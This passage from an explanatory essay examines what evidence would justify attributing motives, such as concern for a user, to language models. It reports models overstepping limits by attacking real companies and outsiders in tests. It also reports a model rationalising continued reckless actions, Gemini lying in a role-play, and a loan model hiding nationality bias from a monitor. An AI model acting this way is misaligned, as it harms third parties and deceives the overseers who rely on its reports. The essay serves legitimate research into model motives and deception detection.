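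These signals might reflect doubts that Mythos 5 did not express, or the question it was processing, since a model can represent "this is real" to reject it. Anthropic warns that the second tool can produce made-up content, and says only that the findings "weakly suggest" a mismatch between the model's output and its internal state.

The same tool sometimes described the model as building a justification for continuing. Such descriptions appeared consistently in 103 of 2,430 answers in which the model said its actions were harmless. Anthropic notes that the descriptions may only summarise the text, because the model was writing an argument that its actions were harmless and would probably have continued. A correct description of the argument would not show whether a drive to continue had produced it.

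The investigators say that in practice they trusted the models' written reasoning and answers to questions more than the internal evidence, because researchers have more experience interpreting what models write. This is sensible given how new the tools are, but a company with complete access to its models' activations still relied heavily on their self-reports.

In the system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic had claimed more confidently that interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware that some of its reckless actions are transgressive while it performs them. Even if that is right, this awareness does not explain why the model takes those actions.

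The experiments with two other models came closer to distinguishing between possible motives. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name closely resembled that of its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real, and further evidence of this made almost no difference. But a notice that access was not permitted reduced how often it acted against the company from about 69 to 23 per cent, and a direct prohibition reduced this to zero. A model that wanted to harm the company, or wanted the secret information whatever the rules, would have had little reason to stop.

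The remaining experiment resembled Batson's offer of an easy escape. An internal research model had started attacking outsiders after its intended target shut down. The investigators returned to the moment when the model discovered the shutdown and told it that it could end the task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. It quit within four turns in every run. When they returned to a later point, after it had begun to consider whether the internet was real, it quit in 40 per cent of runs. Evidently, it had continued partly because it had no acceptable way to stop. The experiment does not show whether the model wanted to complete the task for its own sake, to obey its instructions or to avoid a penalty, because the offer changed what it had been told about all three.

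## What evidence would justify attributing a motive to a network?

Anthropic's investigators found that several motives could explain the same conduct. An invented example helps show what further evidence researchers would need to choose between them. A woman who plans to put her savings into a café shows an AI assistant her business plan and asks what it thinks, clearly hoping for praise. The assistant tells her that the rent would exceed her likely takings and that she would probably lose her money. It may have said this out of concern for her, or because its developers rewarded candid answers during training.

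### Concern and reward

These explanations are compatible because they answer different questions. The reward explains how the assistant came to give candid answers, whereas concern would explain what moved it to give this one. Parents may praise a girl for sharing until she comes to care whether her brother gets a turn. From then on, she shares because she cares about that, even though praise taught her to share.

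If a network's answers scored well in training when they served users' interests, the rewards would have strengthened whatever in the network represented those interests and adjusted its answers to them. But Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, warn against inferring how a system works from the goal of its training. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that one could call genetic fitness the goal of every animal, but animals don't think about it.

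Any real alternative to concern must therefore be something else that moves the assistant now. One candidate is a desire for approval, in which case the assistant would represent which answers its evaluators favour and would want to be candid only as a means to approval. Another is a habit of candour, which would make it criticise weak plans without aiming at anything. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by changing the situation.

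| Change to the situation | If it acts from concern | If it wants approval | If it has a habit of candour |
|---|---|---|---|
| She has signed an unbreakable lease and opens tomorrow | Drops the criticism and helps her limit her losses | Does whatever evaluators seem to favour | Criticises the plan as before |
| The assistant learns that evaluators now prefer encouragement | Still warns her | Encourages her | Still warns her |
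| She takes the warning for a joke | Tries another way to make her understand | Tries again only if evaluators would favour it | Repeats itself or moves on |
| The café belongs to a character in her novel | Comments on the finances only if that helps the novel | Does whatever evaluators seem to favour | Criticises the finances |

Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may want its owner to believe something false, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, the second explanation is more likely.

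All these predictions assume that the assistant believes what the prompt tells it, just as Batson's experiments depended on what his subjects believed. If reward produced real concern, the assistant should behave as the column for concern describes. Its training history would support a separate prediction that, without those rewards, the network would have been less likely to develop this concern.

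### What kind of thing would the motive be?

The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs and desires are real states inside the head. On this view, the assistant is concerned only if the network contains a state with the right content and the right effects. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, explains why such a state is harder to find than a concept. Researchers might find that the network's concepts of the user, her savings and loss are all active without knowing whether they form the proposition that she will lose her savings or that she won't. Even if researchers identified the proposition, they would still have to determine whether the network believes it, aims to make it true, or merely supposes it.

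Chalmers gives an example of this gap. Researchers at Anthropic found a feature in one of their models that was active when the model was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered the user. The feature does not show that the model had the goal of flattering anyone, since a person can be a flatterer without having the concept of flattery.

According to Chalmers, most theories explain what a state represents by the information it carries, how the system uses it, or both. For desires, the usual principle is that a system wants an outcome if it acts in ways that would bring the outcome about if its beliefs were true. So on Fodor's view, internal evidence could settle the question. Researchers would look for states that carry information about how the woman will fare and steer the answer towards what is better for her.

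Researchers need not find these states in any particular place in the network. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) rejects the assumption that there is one correct way to divide a network into parts. It also distinguishes a representation's vehicle, such as a direction in the activations, from its content, which is what the representation stands for. Concern for the woman might have a simple content even if its vehicle is spread over thousands of units.

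Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett held instead that people have beliefs and desires because attributing these states to them predicts what they do. Smith and colleagues adopt a version of this view for AI systems. On their view, the assistant would be concerned to the extent that people could predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent that wants the woman to do well, and it would not need a separate state of concern. They compare the assistant to a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. An opponent could learn to expect these moves, although nothing in the program represents them and each one results from a fresh search.

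On Dennett's view, internal evidence can help to predict what the assistant would do in situations nobody has tried, but it cannot overrule a pattern of behaviour that holds in all of them. This makes motives too easy to have. Ned Block imagined a machine that looks up each reply in an enormous table. With the right table, it would give the woman the same answers as a concerned adviser, yet nothing in it would respond to her interests. If a motive must cause an agent's actions as well as help us predict them, this machine has no concern for her.

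There may also be no fact about the assistant's motive beyond the usefulness of describing it that way. Richard Rorty thought that when we attribute beliefs to people, we are making a claim about how we choose to describe them. Goedecke's *AI interpretability has the same problems as philosophy of mind* applies this view to AI. If this view is right, internal evidence can show that "concerned" is a more or less helpful word, but not that it is true. That evidence might also lead researchers to replace the word with a better one, as Paul Churchland expected neuroscience to do with "belief".

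Chalmers replies that someone could predict everything a network does from its algorithm and still not know why the network does it. He proposes speaking of "generalised" attitudes, which do not require a mind. In this sense, even a thermostat has the goal of keeping a room at 70 degrees Fahrenheit. This is a sensible way to study an assistant's motives without first deciding whether it feels anything, but a system with such a goal may be no more sophisticated than a thermostat.

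Philosophers will not settle these disputes soon, but many of their theories imply that AI systems could have motives. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that, on a wide range of theories, language agents (language models combined with written records of things like their plans) can have beliefs and desires. The main exception is psychofunctionalism, which defines mental states by the roles that scientific psychology discovers for them. Psychofunctionalists may refuse to attribute desires to a system whose internal workings are so unlike ours.

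Much of the practical disagreement disappears if researchers collect evidence about both internal representations and dispositions to act. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) divide their question along these lines in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* An assistant that consistently behaved as the table predicts for concern, but had no identifiable internal state that explained this behavior, would count as concerned on Dennett's view but not on Fodor's. Researchers could still report that it acts as a concerned adviser would.

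### Why beliefs are easier to identify than motives

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether an internal state of a language model is like a belief. The state should be accurate on questions the model can be expected to answer correctly. It should be coherent, so that if it represents a statement as true, it represents the negation as false. It should be uniform, so that the same method of reading it works across subjects, such as cities and arithmetic. The model should also use it to produce its answers. A state can meet each standard to a degree, and the better it meets them, the more useful it is to call it a belief.

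They include all four because each is too weak alone. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, and the probes were right more than 80 per cent of the time on common facts. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent. The probes had evidently learned something that coincided with truth only in the original statements. Coherence has a similar weakness, because a state that tracked what most Westerners believe might also be fairly coherent.

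The standards of coherence, uniformity and use apply to motives with little change. The assistant's concern should not depend on whether the woman writes "savings" or "nest egg", it should extend to a patient or a student, and it should influence what the assistant does. But accuracy has no counterpart, because a desire is neither true nor false, so researchers lose an important way to check a probe. In one study that Chalmers discusses, researchers trained a network on the board game Othello, used probes to read the positions of the pieces, and checked the results against the board. They have no such record of a network's goals, and Chalmers doubts that probing extends to goals without independent information about them.

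Knowing what a network believes doesn't establish its motive. As Herrmann and Levinstein note, true beliefs help a deceiver as much as they help someone who wants to tell the truth. A swindler who hoped to buy the café's equipment cheaply after it failed would also need to know that the plan was bad.

Smith and colleagues point out that an animal probably wants to feed, flee, fight or mate, so observers can usually infer what it believes from its behaviour and a likely desire. With a language model, both the beliefs and the desires are in doubt, and many combinations of them may fit the same behaviour.

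### The model or the character

Even good evidence of concern would not settle whether the concern belongs to the language model or to a character the model produces. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a language model learns to simulate many characters in its first stage of training, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, the woman is talking to something like a character in a story the model is writing. An author can create a kind character without being kind, so the Assistant's concern for the woman would not show that the model is concerned about her.

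Some philosophers would say the character doesn't exist, and so cannot be concerned about anyone. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) argues that it is at least useful to treat characters as if they had beliefs and desires that persist through a conversation, because this predicts the conversation far more efficiently than describing the computation does. On Dennett's view, that is enough for the character to have beliefs and desires. On Fodor's view, the character's concern would have to correspond to a state of the network that is active and influential while the network produces the character's words. The concern would still be a fact about the network, but only while the network is playing that character.

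A model gives up some roles much more readily than others. Smith and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a prompt in which it was a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents beneath the White House, and the President asked whether they were all still secure. Gemini lied to him, but it also described its rigid posture and the adrenaline in its veins, as a novelist might. When the researchers told Gemini to stop role-playing in scenarios like this, it almost always went back to calling itself Gemini. When they instead told it that it was Qwen, a rival company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. They suggest that this more plausible prompt had changed what it believed about itself.

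Researchers could have the model play the café's landlord, who will profit if the woman signs the lease, while she asks about her real savings. If the warnings stop, the concern probably belonged to the Assistant character. If the landlord still warns her, the concern depends less on the character, although the model may have slipped back into being the Assistant. Knowing that the Assistant is concerned, and how easily a prompt can replace it with another character, may be enough to predict what the woman will be told.

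### Seven tests of a motive

None of these works sets a standard for motives. Herrmann and Levinstein's standards concern beliefs, Hu and colleagues' principles concern mechanisms, and Smith and colleagues' criticisms concern deception. The seven tests below combine their criteria with lessons from brain research. The choice and order of the tests, and the conclusions that remain when one fails, are a proposal, not an established method. All the café figures are invented.

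Researchers should write down the rival motives and their predictions, as in the table, before they examine the network. Hu and colleagues recommend something similar for rival accounts of what a component does. Without this step, almost any result can seem to be evidence of concern. If the rivals predict the same behaviour and internal effects in every case, researchers can say only that one of them is present. Sometimes there may be nothing more to find out. Smith and colleagues describe a man who believes he left his keycard at home. They doubt that there is always a fact about whether he believes it is in the bedroom or in a coat pocket. Similarly, there may be no fact about whether the assistant wants the woman to keep her savings or to avoid hardship.

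**Selectivity measured against a base rate.** A direction in the network's activations might be active in 80 per cent of the assistant's warnings to people with money at risk, and in 20 per cent of its equally blunt comments on fictional businesses. It is then four times as likely to be active when the risk is real. Researchers can measure this ratio because they write the prompts, but they cannot measure how strongly the activity favours concern over other motives without known cases of concern. Even if that ratio were also four to one, someone who thought that 10 per cent of such warnings came from concern should raise the estimate to only 31 per cent for a warning in which the direction is active.

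The probe must also be simple. Goedecke imagines a mind-reader who knows German and finds a pattern in the brain of someone who doesn't. The pattern marks every German verb that person sees, but only because the mind-reader knows German can he pick it out. A powerful probe could likewise compute who has money at risk rather than read it from the network. Even with a simple probe, if the direction is just as active for fictional businesses, it may help to predict blunt answers but is no evidence of concern.

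**A causal effect in the predicted direction.** The assistant has a belief about what the woman stands to lose, and a swindler would pay as much attention to that loss as a friend would, but respond differently. If researchers strengthen the network's representation of her possible loss, a concerned assistant should warn her more insistently, while a swindler should become more reassuring. An assistant with only a habit of candour should change very little. In every case, the assistant's estimates of her rent and takings should stay the same. If they change, the intervention may have altered its view of the plan instead. This test extends Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use. In a study they cite, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark altered directions that seemed to represent truth, which made models treat false statements as true and true ones as false.

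If the warnings do not change, researchers can say that the network represents her possible loss, but not that this representation led it to warn her. They also should not conclude that the network has no concern, because a second route may produce the warning on its own.

An assistant might warn a user more insistently when she has more to lose because it is concerned for her, or because it wants approval and evaluators would expect it to. To separate these motives, researchers could test for a double dissociation by erasing the representation of her possible loss in some runs and the representation of what evaluators favour in others. If the assistant acts from concern, the first change might reduce the share of runs with a warning from 90 to 30 per cent, while the assistant still adapts its tone to the evaluators' taste. The second change should stop it from adapting its tone but leave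 the warnings near 90 per cent.

If erasing either representation stops the warnings, researchers can say that both contribute. One explanation would be that the assistant attends to her interests as a means to approval, so its concern would be instrumental. But each erasure might also have disrupted the network in some general way. The test, which comes from neuropsychology, also cannot distinguish concern from a habit of candour, because a habit may involve no representation of a goal that researchers could erase. To distinguish them, researchers need the changes of situation in the table.

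**The same result in new situations.** Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of uniformity suggests testing the network with people who have worrying symptoms or weak essays, as well as those with business plans. Evidence from a single kind of task often has a simpler explanation. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that summarised loan applications for another copy of itself, which made the decisions. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. Smith and colleagues think this was more likely a reflex produced by such narrow training than an attempt to hide its reasons from the monitor.

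Some of the new situations should let the assistant act as well as talk, because conversation alone gives few chances to see whether its actions match its words. For example, the assistant could have time for only one more step, and have to choose between checking the rent on which the woman's savings depend and adding a chart that evaluators would like. Other situations should not mention her welfare, because a model may be able to consider it when asked but seldom do so unprompted. If the result holds only for business plans, researchers can still claim that the assistant is disposed to warn people about bad ones.

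Evidence from probes, sparse autoencoders, interventions and behaviour should all support the same motive, and the result should hold across training runs. Two probes trained on the same labels hardly count as separate methods. If the methods give different results, the finding may depend on how researchers measured it, and they should report it as the result of one method.

Researchers could attribute a motive to one network without finding it across training runs. If they train the assistant again from different random numbers and the new version lacks the concern, the first version may still have had it, just as one of two sisters may be kind and the other not. But they could not then say that this kind of training produces the motive. Hu and colleagues would also have them compare the two versions at a more general level than individual components.

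Researchers could check the other six tests on networks whose training differs in a known way. For example, they could reward one copy of a network for blunt criticism, whatever its effects, and another for how well simulated users fare after taking its advice. Seeing whether the tests can tell many such pairs apart, including pairs trained by unfamiliar methods, would let researchers estimate how often the tests go wrong.

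Models with planted objectives serve a similar purpose, but their objectives are less certain than they look. Smith and colleagues gave up their hope that researchers could train a belief into a model and then take it for granted, because researchers have to check whether the training worked using the same methods they would use on any other model. One study they cite found that training on invented documents implanted some beliefs but failed to implant others, especially implausible ones. The copy rewarded for users' welfare might likewise have learned to care about its score. A test that correctly picked out this copy would have identified how it was trained, which is good but incomplete evidence of what it wants.

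If the tests cannot tell the pairs apart, their results may still describe the café assistant correctly. Researchers might know that it represents what the woman could lose, that this representation makes it warn her, and that the evaluators' preferences do not affect the warning. But they would not know how often a network with these properties is concerned about the user, so they should describe the properties without using the word "concern".
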